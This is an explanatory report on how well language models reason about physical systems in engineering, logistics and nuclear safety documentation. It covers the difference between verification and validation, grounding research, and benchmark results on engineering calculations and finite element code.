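# Language models in engineering, logistics and safety analysis: how well they reason about physical things, and what human reviewers must check

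## What are language models used for in engineering, logistics and safety work, and why are mistakes there costly?

A language model is an AI system trained mainly to predict text, and often trained on images as well. It answers requests in words, numbers or program code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such systems widely known. Engineers, supply planners and safety analysts now use them to draft structural calculations, compare materials, time orders and fill in safety documents. Agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools, do some of this work. An agent can open files, run programs and produce a document over many steps before a person looks at the result.

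Engineering offices had powerful software long before language models. A solver is a conventional program that computes a result from equations. For example, an engineer enters a structure's shape, material and loads, and the solver returns stresses and deflections. A finite element program does this by dividing the structure into many small pieces and solving the equations for all of them together. According to Structure magazine's *AI vs Hand Calculations*, engineers mostly calculated by hand until about 1980 and now use hand calculations chiefly to spot-check the computer's results.

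A language model composes its answer piece by piece from patterns in its training data and can give a different answer to the same question the next day, whereas a solver returns the same numbers for the same input. Some firms use both together. At Henderson Engineers, a building-design firm, agents sit between the engineer and the firm's existing calculation tools, which still produce the numbers. Its technology chief, Dustin Schafer, says in EC&M's *Inside the Electrical Industry’s AI Learning Curve* that the firm does not rely on the agents themselves for an answer.

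Four small tasks illustrate the work. An engineer gives a beam's span, load and supports and asks for a steel section that is strong and stiff enough. A designer asks which stainless steel to use for the bolts of a seaside handrail, where salt in the air pits some grades but not others. A warehouse manager asks when to reorder pump seals. The warehouse uses 40 a week, delivery takes three weeks, and the manager wants 60 in reserve, so the model should advise ordering when stock falls to 40 × 3 + 60 = 180. The fourth task is part of hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, made before the harm occurs. Analysts often do this on a worksheet. In one row, they might write that cooling water stops because the pump has lost power, the vessel overheats, and a high-temperature alarm warns the operator.

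All four call for physical-world reasoning, which means working out from a description how real objects, materials or flows of goods will behave. The physical part of a task can be easy to miss, even when the written part is trivial. For example, if the high-temperature alarm runs off the same power supply as the pump, a power failure that stops the pump will also disable the alarm, so the plant loses the safeguard listed in that row just when it needs it. A reviewer couldn't tell this from the wording of the row.

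In engineering, verification means checking that a result follows correctly from its stated inputs and rules. Validation means checking that the inputs, assumptions and result fit the real object and its purpose. The reorder point of 180 passes verification because the sum is right. But suppose the supplier's three weeks leave out shipping and customs, and the seals really take five weeks to arrive. At 40 a week, 180 seals last four and a half weeks, so the shelf is empty for the last half week.

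### A correct calculation of the wrong beam

Take a beam 4 metres long that carries 10 kilonewtons on every metre, roughly the weight of a tonne per metre. The quantity that decides how strong it must be is the bending moment, a measure of the bending effect of the load at each point along the beam. Its largest value depends on how the ends are held. A simply supported beam rests on a support at each end and can rotate there. A cantilever is fixed into a wall at one end and free at the other, like a balcony. With w for the load per metre, L for the length, E for the stiffness of the material and I for a property of the cross-section, the standard results are:

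| | Simply supported | Cantilever |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bending moment | wL²/8 = 20 kNm, at mid-span | wL²/2 = 80 kNm, at the wall |
| Largest deflection | 5wL⁴/384EI | wL⁴/8EI |
| Side in tension | bottom | top |

Under the same uniform load, a cantilever has to resist four times the maximum bending moment of a simply supported beam of the same length. It also sags 9.6 times as far, whatever material and cross-section the two beams share, because their deflection coefficients are 1/8 and 5/384.

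Suppose the drawing shows a cantilever and the model reads it as a beam on two supports. The model can still use a real formula, get the arithmetic right and give the answer in kilonewton-metres. But a steel section chosen to work at 60 per cent of its yield stress (the stress at which steel bends for good) would have a calculated stress of 240 per cent of yield in the real structure. The damage is worse in reinforced concrete, because the main steel bars belong on the side in tension and the calculation puts them on the opposite side. Checking each line of the calculation would not reveal the mistake, so someone has to look at the support on the drawing or at the site.

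Slips of this kind stand out more as cruder ones disappear. In *ChatGPT and beam bending* (2023), ChatGPT gave the correct deflection formula for a simply supported beam, but then mixed feet with inches and multiplied incorrectly. *ChatGPT and beam bending redux* (2025) returned to a problem ChatGPT had failed, a cantilever with a single load at mid-length, and this time ChatGPT's answer, 5PL³/48EI, was right. One textbook problem is weak evidence, and benchmark scores are a better guide to how often models succeed, but the improvement is consistent with what the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of the US engineering firms' trade association, expects in *Leading Through AI Risk* (August 2026). The institute expects that as AI-generated work becomes more accurate and persuasive, engineers will struggle less with obvious errors and more with subtle ones and with assumptions that merely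 look reasonable. Its evidence is 21 interviews with firm leaders, public clients, insurers and lawyers, licensing officials, software vendors and consultants, which it says do not measure how common any view is.

### Why these errors cost more than errors in prose

If an engineering analysis is wrong about how a structure is supported, the error can end up built into the concrete, where it is expensive to correct. A false sentence in a memo also misleads its readers, but correcting it only takes a new version.

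A design mistake can stay hidden for years. Design codes require a margin of safety, and on most days a structure carries far less load than its designer allowed for, so an undersized beam can stand until heavy snow or a crowd arrives. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Safety lessons from CROSS UK reports* describes an offshore lattice mast whose top part failed at its bolted connections. The person who reported the failure was concerned that this part, unlike the rest of the tower, had been designed for wind but not for waves.

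Mistakes are also hard to undo once they have been built or shipped. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS* describes a faulty computer model that underestimated both the deflection of a slab and the steel it needed. Nobody checked the output with a basic hand calculation, and builders cast the slab with less than half the required reinforcement. It cracked, and the owner faced major strengthening work. The Institution of Civil Engineers also describes a project in which several columns of an eight-storey building were missing from drawings generated by a 3D model, and the omission went through to construction. Shipping mistakes are less serious but still slow to correct, since a container of the wrong valves can be at sea for weeks before anyone can send it back.

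One mistake can also recur across many projects. A building control officer in the UK kept noticing the same calculation error, and investigators eventually found a flaw in the design software. Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures' *CROSS Safety Report* (April 2026) described structural analysis software that listed the wrong properties for a steel section, an error that could affect every user who selected that section. People also spread errors by copying. Building Engineer's *CROSS UK Report 1298* concerns an engineer who pasted another firm's collapse calculations into a submission for a rooftop extension, under his own firm's name. According to the comment on the case, anyone who copies a design probably also copies its unstated assumptions and mistakes.

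None of these cases involved a language model. They show the consequences of ordinary human and software errors, and language models add a quick new way to reuse a template. If a firm saves a prompt that treats every beam end as a simple support, every job that uses the prompt will contain that assumption.

### Present use

Estimates of how many engineers use these tools vary widely with who runs the survey and what it asks. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reported in December on a worldwide survey of 1,000 building and engineering professionals by the software company Bluebeam. It found that 27 per cent used AI in their operations, and 94 per cent of those planned to use it more in 2026. Engineering Management Institute's *The Present & Future of Work in Engineering & Architecture* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of more than 300 professionals used AI at work, but only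 21 per cent did so daily. Arup's *Architects and engineers relying daily on AI to design cities and infrastructure* reports that 36 per cent of engineers, architects and planners surveyed used AI daily. That survey covered more than 5,000 people in ten countries, according to Building Design+Construction's *U.S. leads the world in AI for the built environment*.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. A person can use a chatbot at work while their firm has no AI in its operations, and Arup's question also covered specialist tools other than language models. Using AI at work may also involve very little engineering. An executive at the contractor Black & Veatch told EC&M that he uses it to turn emails into slides. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* lists more technical uses: finding design codes, building finite element models, designing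 structural elements, writing reports and assessing existing structures. The surveys cover people who design buildings and infrastructure, so they don't cover AI use in warehouses or freight.

Far more US engineers use AI than fully trust it. *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI, But Only 6% Fully Trust It* (Allwork.Space, 2026) reports a survey in which 6 per cent of US engineers said they trust AI results without verification. The figure is second-hand and deserves some caution, but it fits what the ACEC Research Institute heard in its interviews.

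Standards bodies have begun to build their own language models. In July 2026, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and Articul8 announced a model built on ASME's engineering standards (ASME and Articul8, 2026). ASME publishes about 600 codes and standards, including the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. Engineers can question the model directly, and firms can connect it to their own software and agents. The model should help engineers find the right clause, but the announcement contains no test results, so its accuracy is unknown. Even with the right clause, misreading how a beam is supported still leads to the wrong choice of beam.

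The best-documented use is in nuclear licensing. Before a reactor may run, its developer must submit a safety analysis of the plant, its hazards and its safeguards, which takes teams of specialists a long time to write. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced in July 2025 that it would work with Microsoft on drafting these documents with AI. The laboratory's *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, tested Microsoft's tool on one introductory chapter for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a test facility. The tool ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, as a group of agents that divided the research, writing and review. Nuclear safety analysts then read the chapter.

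The readers judged the chapter a usable first draft and estimated that it could save about half the writing time, though nobody timed the work. The chapter also contained errors. The facility's design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at the test pressure, but the tool wrote 10,500. A reader without the design document would have no reason to find 10,500 less likely than 5,500. The chapter also gave the reactor's heat output as 600 megawatts, when the facility was built for at most 20, and described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which are features of other reactor types but not this one.

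Some of this came from the set-up, because the tool could not read tables or images in the source documents and the people who wrote the prompts were not safety specialists. The choice of model also mattered. Sinha Roy and colleagues gave the tool an average score of 2.5 out of 5 on one section of the chapter, compared with 3.3 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both newer models gave the leak limit correctly. GPT-5.2 earned full marks for factual correctness even though it left out the reactor protection system, the equipment that shuts the reactor down.

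A second test, in March 2026, went further. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026) reports that Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, turned an existing safety analysis into a 208-page draft in the format of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. Gordian generated the draft in one day, compared with the four to six weeks a team usually needs, but an expert then had to review it. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the expert compared the result to a "Revision 0" document, meaning a first issue. The tool still needed work on telling a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range. Both numbers come from real documents, and swapping them is a validation failure much like the misread beam.

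AI drafting is spreading to related tasks. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) has proposed a method for drafting the safety reports needed to transport very small reactors, which involve both logistics and hazard analysis. Bill Gates, founder of the reactor company TerraPower, said in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check its plans and designs and to help with permits, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). In the same article, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory estimates that AI gets experts "between 70 and 90%" of the way, and says the expert is responsible for examining the result. The regulator, the NRC, is adopting AI too. Its chief AI officer wants AI to help technical reviewers find information faster without compromising the independence of their decisions, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate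 its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

### The record of failures

A general search of open web sources found no confirmed case of a language model's error causing a collapse, a leak or a lost shipment in professional work. Insurers' claim files, accident investigations and incident databases may contain cases that the search missed.

*A Forensic Analysis of LLM Math Errors* (Kiers, 2026) describes the one physical failure with a detailed public account. In May 2023 Kiers, who is not a structural engineer, put up steel poles about 7 feet tall in a back garden for a children's obstacle course. He had asked ChatGPT how hard a rope could pull on the top of a pole, and its answers ranged from about 43 pounds to 51,857. The largest came from using the thickness of the pipe wall instead of the pipe's radius, an error that a units check would miss because both are lengths. Kiers rejected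 the low answers because he thought steel was stronger than that, and accepted 3,203 pounds. That number came from Euler's formula for a column that buckles under a load from above, but a rope pulls sideways, which makes the pole a cantilever. He later estimated that an ideal pole loaded this way would start to bend permanently at 140 to 194 pounds. The poles bent almost at once. He blames himself as much as ChatGPT, which had repeatedly told him to consult a structural engineer.

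The lack of professional cases is weak evidence of safety. Reporting is patchy. CROSS, the confidential scheme behind several of the cases above, depends on volunteers and has published a little over 1,000 reports in twenty years. Even a reported failure may never be traced to a model. The public clients in the ACEC Research Institute's interviews cared little whether a firm used AI so long as the answer was right, and participants generally did not want firms to document every use. Legal responsibility does not depend on the tool, so a dispute can end without anyone establishing where a wrong number came from. A couple of participants said, though, that litigation over AI-assisted engineering is beginning to develop.

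Time is the most important factor. A storm with a 2 per cent chance of occurring in any given year has only about a 6 per cent chance of occurring within three years, and few structures designed with a language model's help have stood for three years.

A more favourable reading is possible, because much of the use so far is paperwork and engineers may be catching the errors before anything gets built. Models may even prevent some errors. *Artificial Intelligence and Error Reduction* (2025), from the Get It Right Initiative, a UK non-profit that works to cut construction mistakes, promotes AI for that purpose. Choosing between the readings would require knowing how many built designs contain model-written work, which nobody can count if firms do not record it.

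## Can a system trained mostly on text know how physical things behave?

One possible explanation for both the misread beam and the bent garden poles is that a language model has never pushed, lifted or dropped anything. On this view, it lacks what cognitive scientists call sensorimotor grounding, a link between a concept and bodily experience, such as having felt a beam flex. If physical judgement depends on that link, some errors will remain even with more text and larger models. Otherwise, the errors have other causes, and there may be other ways to fix them.

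### The argument that words are not enough

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. Dictionaries define words using other words. Someone who looks up "cantilever" finds "beam", "fixed" and "end", and looking those up leads to more words. A person who knew none of them could keep looking up words forever without learning what a beam is. People avoid this problem because they learn some words by seeing, touching and using the things the words name, and can then learn other words from descriptions.

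*Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025) applies the argument to ChatGPT. Harnad holds that learning from descriptions depends on learning from the things themselves. ChatGPT has only the descriptions, so in his view it doesn't understand what it writes. To understand, it would need to be a robot that connected its words to objects by interacting with them. Harnad is surprised by how much ChatGPT can do without understanding, and suspects that regularities in language that show up only in enormous amounts of text explain much of this ability. His argument is about understanding rather than performance, so it doesn't imply that ChatGPT will size a beam badly.

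Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and starts replying in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

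However, the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. A language model's training text includes accounts of bears, sticks and beams by people who have dealt with them.

### Borrowed experience

The main reply is based on that difference. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) agree with Harnad that models have no direct access to the world. They argue that models get around the grounding problem, without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded.

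They also define when this works. A person in situation h has a question and some background knowledge. Let P_human(h) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable written sources, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that the person asking takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), meaning that the sources would support every claim in P_AI(h). A hallucination is a claim in P_AI(h) that is outside P_human(h).

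The same prompt can come from different situations. A safe answer may then contain only claims that hold in all of them, so it has to lie in the intersection of their P_human sets. In the beam example from the first section, the question "What is the largest bending moment in a 4-metre beam carrying 10 kilonewtons per metre?" could come from someone with a beam on two supports, where the answer is 20 kNm, or from someone with a cantilever, where it is 80 kNm. Neither number is in the intersection, so the safe answer is that the moment depends on the supports.

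A sound answer can also be false, because the written sources can be wrong. If a design table misprints a steel section's properties, a model's answer that repeats the misprint still counts as sound. A person can also go and look at the beam itself. Floridi and colleagues draw this direct route as an arrow from the person to the world, and their diagram has no equivalent arrow for the model.

Another reply is that grounding may matter less than the argument assumes. According to *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, informed people disagree about the role grounding plays even in human thought, so its absence doesn't automatically rule out language models as models of the mind. The useful question is then whether grounded and ungrounded concepts differ measurably. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, describe human concepts as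 coming from both the senses and language. Qiu (2025) goes further and reports that structured, human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone, and that these concepts match people's judgements and correspond to patterns of brain activity.

People born blind offer a partial test, since they learn about some visual properties through language. Research reviewed in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that blind people can learn a good deal about shape, texture and size this way but struggle to sort animals by colour. Blind people can also touch and hear, so these results probably overstate what a model can learn from text alone.

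### Comparing human and model concepts

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of models with people. It used about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated. Some questions had no direct link to the senses, such as how exciting or calming a word is. Others asked how strongly people experience the thing through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body, such as how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso. Four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) answered the same questions with the same instructions, four times each.

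People disagree on such questions, so the fair standard is how well one person's ratings match another's. For each model and type of question, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model matched people less well than people matched each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on questions without a direct sensory link, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. Those six sensory and movement comparisons all involved GPT-4. The other three models fell short on every type of sensory and movement question.

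The grounding argument predicts this pattern, but the models are old and the task is unlike engineering work. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes the weakness as a problem with isolated words, whereas an engineering question comes with dimensions, materials and loads.

More recent models still differ from people when the prompt doesn't specify what kind of properties to list. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models for four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For a word like "justice", people tend to mention feelings, situations and other people. The models relied more on related words and mentioned emotions and inner states much less often. The researchers calculated the share of answers in each category for each word, then correlated the models' shares with people's, where 1 is a perfect match and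 0 is no relationship. The best model reached 0.37, while two groups of people would reach an estimated 0.97. Larger models did no better, and models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

The gap narrowed sharply when the researchers directly asked the same 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including touch, colour, movement and emotion. The best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and on this task larger models did do better. The models therefore contained much of the information but didn't produce it unprompted.

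If engineering knowledge behaved the same way, a model might correctly explain, when asked, that a pump and its alarm shouldn't share a power supply, but still leave the point out of a hazard worksheet. Chlapanis and colleagues didn't test engineering knowledge, and "justice" is a very different concept from a pump. Still, their result is a reason not to treat a good answer to a direct question as proof that the model will raise the issue unprompted.

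### Adding pictures and human ratings

Evidence is mixed on whether training on images helps, as it should if the problem is a lack of sensory experience. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images matched people better on visual questions, but such models can also differ from text-only models in size and general ability. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which also handles sound and video and which they believed to be similar in size. GPT-4o was no better grounded across the 3,611 words they tested.

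In a cleaner test, Yang and colleagues wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions meant to be easy for anyone with a body, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether your elbows are above your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. They compared four text-only models with versions of the same models further trained on images. The image-trained versions scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of all the models tested, at 69 per cent, while seven graduate students averaged 86 per cent.

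The breakdown by type of question fits poorly with the simplest version of the grounding argument. On questions about touch, hearing, taste and smell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.6 per cent and the students 88. It fell short only on the visual questions, where it scored 60 per cent and the students 85. The hardest of these involved turning or folding shapes in the mind. One was where the bottom edge of a rectangle ends up if you flip the rectangle about its left side. Claude 3.5 Sonnet said the top and compared the movement to a door swinging on its hinge, although the bottom edge of a swinging door stays at the bottom.

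A model can learn that pineapples are rough without touching one, because many people have written that they are, but no text records where every edge of every shape goes when the shape turns. Mistakes in this kind of spatial reasoning matter in engineering, where someone has to work out which face of a slab is in tension before deciding where to put the steel. However, the models tested date from 2024, and Yang and colleagues note that the shape questions may just need more steps of reasoning than the others.

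A cheaper remedy is to train a model on human ratings. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The study measured whether words that people rated as similar in sensation and movement were also similar in the model's ratings. The correlation rose from 0.19 before the extra training to 0.72 afterwards. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. Training on sensory ratings alone also improved the match for movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

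The improvement depended heavily on the form of the training. A copy trained on questions and answers about sensory properties, instead of on ratings, improved little at giving ratings, and on 5 of the 11 scales it was no better than the original model. A model can therefore learn to give human-like ratings without a body, which weakens ratings as a measure of bodily experience. A better rating score also does not guarantee improvement on a different task.

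### Physics learned from descriptions

*Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Semakin, Losev and colleagues, 2026) tests models against a physical standard instead of the human answers used in these other studies. A molecule can twist into different shapes without breaking any bonds, and shapes with lower energy are more stable. The researchers gave 28 models the coordinates of every atom in 30 shapes of each of 27 unnamed molecules, 810 shapes in all, and asked them to rank each molecule's shapes from most to least stable.

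They scored each ranking against energies from a quantum-mechanical calculation, counting only pairs of shapes with clearly different energies. If C is the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order, the score is (C − D)/(C + D). A perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a fully reversed ranking scores −1. For comparison, they ran force fields, conventional programs that estimate a molecule's energy from formulas.

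| | Score | Pairs in the right order (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| MMFF94 (force field) | 0.93 | 97% |
| GFN-FF (force field) | 0.72 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.67 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.61 | 81% |
| UFF (force field) | 0.23 | 62% |

Models from 2024 and early 2025 mostly did little better than guessing. The newer results are hard to explain by memorization, because the researchers rotated the coordinates, added two molecules whose shapes appear in no public data, and found that models couldn't recall the published energies when asked. These results are strong evidence that a system trained mainly on text can work out some physical facts from a description. MMFF94 still made far fewer mistakes than any language model, which is a reason to use a solver when a good one exists.

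The models made these errors because they had learned to rely on counting hydrogen bonds. A hydrogen bond is a weak attraction between a hydrogen atom in one part of a molecule and, typically, an oxygen or nitrogen atom in another. Chemists often write about these bonds, and a shape with more of them is usually more stable. That rule held in 715 of the 805 pairs where the two shapes had different numbers of hydrogen bonds, and many recent models were almost perfect on those pairs. On the other 90 pairs, GPT-6 Astra scored −0.72, which means that it got about six pairs in seven backwards, and it was still one of the better models.

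Ring strain, the stress in a molecule whose atoms form a closed loop, gave the models more trouble. It builds up from many small distortions, and chemists have no equally simple way to describe their combined effect. Semakin and colleagues conclude that models' physical reasoning has the same gaps as scientific writing. On pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds, many models ranked more accurately for the molecules where their own explanations mentioned hydrogen bonds more often. The weakest models ranked poorly even when they used the term often. This link is only a correlation, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its ranking. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were partial exceptions and did well even on molecules with few hydrogen bonds to discuss. The sample is also small, with 27 molecules and only 90 pairs that break the rule.

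Many engineering rules hold in most cases but not all. Making a part thicker usually makes it safer, but it also adds weight, and the extra stiffness can cause the part to carry more of the load. If the finding about molecules carries over to engineering, we should expect language models to confidently apply good rules to cases they don't fit.

### When the model has to find out for itself

Semakin and colleagues gave the models every coordinate, but on a real job someone usually has to gather the facts. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this by putting seven of them in charge of a physics simulator. The models had 26 tools for pushing and moving objects, letting time run, and reading positions and speeds. Each of the 105 scenes asked for something that the opening description didn't give, such as which of several spheres is hollow, or how much friction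 there is between a block and a slope. Each model tried the scenes with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 rounds of tool use.

Overall scores ranged from 25 to 67 per cent. Extra rounds helped some models a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 29.5 per cent with 5 rounds to 66.7 per cent with 20, while GPT-5.5 stayed at around 50 per cent. The models were better at identifying an object with a given property than at producing a number.

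The hardest scenes involved only one physical idea but needed a series of experiments, each depending on the result of the last. Six of the seven models scored 25 per cent or less on the basic version of these scenes. In a related scene, models had to find the angle at which an object starts to slide. The way to do it is to tilt the slope step by step and watch. One model gave the slope's existing angle as its answer, with three of its five rounds unused.

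Chan and colleagues attribute the failures to poor experimental procedure rather than gaps in the models' understanding of physics. That is probably right for the sliding test, though their own list of common failures includes using the wrong formula. The scores are also rough, because some categories have only five scenes and the strict automatic marking failed 150 answers that deserved a pass under a second set of rules. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the strongest models on the molecules, weren't among the seven models tested.

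The simulator reported everything as text, so a model with no body could have done each experiment properly. In many of the runs, the model lacked the habit of checking. That habit is separate from sensorimotor grounding, and better training might instil it without giving a model any senses.

### Does a gap in concepts mean bad engineering?

A great deal of engineering knowledge exists as equations, and using an equation takes no bodily experience. People understand physical things through their bodies, while models have no bodies and rate physical words differently from people, but it doesn't follow that models will misjudge physical things and so make engineering errors.

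A truss, which is a frame of straight bars joined at their ends, is a good example. In the simplest truss, two equal bars lean against each other like an upside-down V. Suppose each bar makes an angle of 30 degrees with the ground and a load of 10 kilonewtons hangs from the top. The upward pushes of the two bars have to balance the load, so 2F sin 30° = 10, and the force F in each bar is 10 kilonewtons. If the bars lie flatter, at 10 degrees, the force rises to almost 29 kilonewtons. Anyone who has tried to pull a loaded washing line straight has a feel for why flatter angles require more force, but someone without that experience can still use the equation to predict the effect and calculate its size.

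Bodily intuition can also mislead. In one anecdote, Kiers rejected the more accurate estimates for his garden poles because they conflicted with his sense of how strong steel is.

The equation for the truss assumes that the feet of the two bars can't slide apart. In the flatter truss, each foot pushes outwards with a force of about 28 kilonewtons. Whether the ground or a tie holds the feet in place depends on the particular structure, so a model can't learn it from reading about trusses in general. It can get that fact from a drawing, photograph or measurement of the structure, if someone provides one and the model uses it.

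Researchers would need to measure grounding and engineering errors in the same models to connect the two kinds of evidence. Comparing scores across existing models would provide only weak evidence of a link, because newer models tend to improve at everything together. Semakin and colleagues found that accuracy on molecules rose with scores on abstract puzzles, which they attributed mostly to general progress.

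An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could train one copy of a model on sensorimotor ratings, as Wu and colleagues did, and another copy on an equal number of unrelated ratings, such as the age at which people learn a word. Both copies would solve engineering problems with known answers. Some problems would need only the stated equations, and others would depend on a physical fact that the question leaves out, such as feet being free to slide. If the first copy made fewer errors than the second only on the problems with a missing fact, that would suggest that grounding matters for engineering. A null result would be harder to interpret, because ratings are a poor substitute for experience. The experiment would be stronger if the first copy were trained on data from touch sensors and motion capture, which Yang and colleagues suggest for future training.

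Xu and colleagues, Chlapanis and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all compared words and ratings, and none of them reports a link to engineering errors. It is unclear whether anyone else has run such a study. For now, models' lack of a body is a plausible explanation for some engineering mistakes, but it doesn't show how often models make them.

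## How well do models carry out engineering calculations and design projects?

The best language models now solve most textbook engineering questions. On the most realistic set of design projects so far, the best model earned about half the available marks, and many of its designs failed at least one safety or feasibility requirement. A textbook question supplies the load, span and supports and has one right answer, whereas on a project an engineer has to find those facts in drawings, schedules and emails, work out which versions are current, and produce a design that meets dozens of requirements at once.

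### Textbook questions

In a 2025 study, a language model outscored the average student in statics, the mechanics of structures and objects at rest, by 82 per cent to 75.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, sorted 1,760 problems into three levels of difficulty and gave them to 16 models. They illustrate the levels with questions about a drone. The Level 1 question asks how much energy the drone uses at 200 watts for 30 minutes, which takes one formula and a conversion from minutes to seconds (360,000 joules). The Level 2 question asks whether an 8,000 milliamp-hour battery at 11.1 volts will last for a 6-kilometre flight at 30 kilometres an hour, if the drone draws 180 watts on the flat second half and 20 per cent more on the uphill first half. It will, because the 12-minute trip takes about 40 watt-hours and the battery holds about 89. The Level 3 question asks for the design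 of a delivery system that balances range, payload and cost, and has no single right answer.

The models averaged 82.9 per cent at Level 1 and 66.6 per cent at Level 2. The leading models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 80 per cent at Level 2. All 16 models are at least a year old, so newer models probably do better.

Many of the questions came from public collections that the models may have seen in training. To check for memorization, Zhou and colleagues changed the wording or the numbers and asked again, and the Level 2 average fell to 61.6 per cent. Adding the relevant formulas and constants to the altered problems raised the average to 68.6 per cent, and rewriting each problem as pure mathematics raised it to 79.2 per cent.

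The last of these gains is partly evidence that models calculate well but struggle to turn a physical situation into equations. However, the rewritten problems also leave less engineering for the model to do. In one original problem, a platform 2 metres wide sinks 1 centimetre under a load of 60 kilograms, and the model must find the platform's length. To do so, it has to use the fact that the extra water displaced weighs as much as the load. The mathematical version only requires calculating 60 / (2 × 0.01 × 1,000), which is 3. A model that solves only the mathematical version may not understand buoyancy.

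The misread beam in the first section is a mistake of this kind, because the error comes before any arithmetic. Strong models made fewer such mistakes in this test. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.2 points when the wording changed and gained about 2.5 points from each kind of help, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 37.3 per cent on the reworded problems and 69.4 per cent on the mathematical versions. However, these questions state everything in words. Zhou and colleagues left out problems that depend on complex diagrams, but engineers would normally use a diagram to see how a beam is held.

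### Writing the analysis program

Engineers also ask models to write code that analyses a structure. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) contains 33 programming tasks from a first graduate course in computational mechanics, the subject behind finite element software. A task might be to divide a rectangle into small elements, or to work out how a frame moves under load. The researchers ran each model's program on several inputs and accepted it only if every output matched that of a correct program.

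The strongest model from each of three companies tried every task five times:

| Model | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all five times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30 of 33 | 26 of 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29 of 33 | 16 of 33 |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 33 | 19 of 33 |

The gap between the columns matters to anyone who tests a model once and then relies on it. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 29 of these tasks at least once, but it also failed at least once on 13 of those 29. Difficulty didn't always predict failure. GPT-5 failed all five attempts at dividing a bar into equal pieces, one of the simplest tasks in the set.

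Three of the tasks went unsolved by all the models. All three involved buckling, the sudden sideways bending of a slender member under compression. To predict buckling, a program must account for how the force already in a member changes its stiffness. Compression makes a member easier to push sideways, and tension makes it harder, as with a guitar string. For a beam in three dimensions, a table of 144 numbers called the geometric stiffness matrix describes this effect. All three models got the table wrong every time. Gemini 3 Pro's version was valid code, but it left out some terms and used wrong formulas for others.

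When the researchers supplied that table and the other component functions, all three models completed the buckling analysis in all five attempts. The models could follow the procedure, but they had trouble writing the table. This weakness should matter more when someone asks a chatbot for a quick script than in an office whose agent calls an established structural program, because that agent doesn't need to write the table.

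Mohammadzadeh and colleagues also asked the models to write tests for the code. A good test has to pass a correct program and fail programs with known mistakes. One faulty program swaps a beam's stiffness in its two bending directions, as if a plank were as stiff lying flat as it is standing on edge. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 73.8 per cent. On the full buckling analysis, every model scored zero, including the three that could write the analysis correctly when given the component functions. A model may therefore fail to detect errors in an analysis even if it can write that analysis correctly. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

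### Design questions without a single answer

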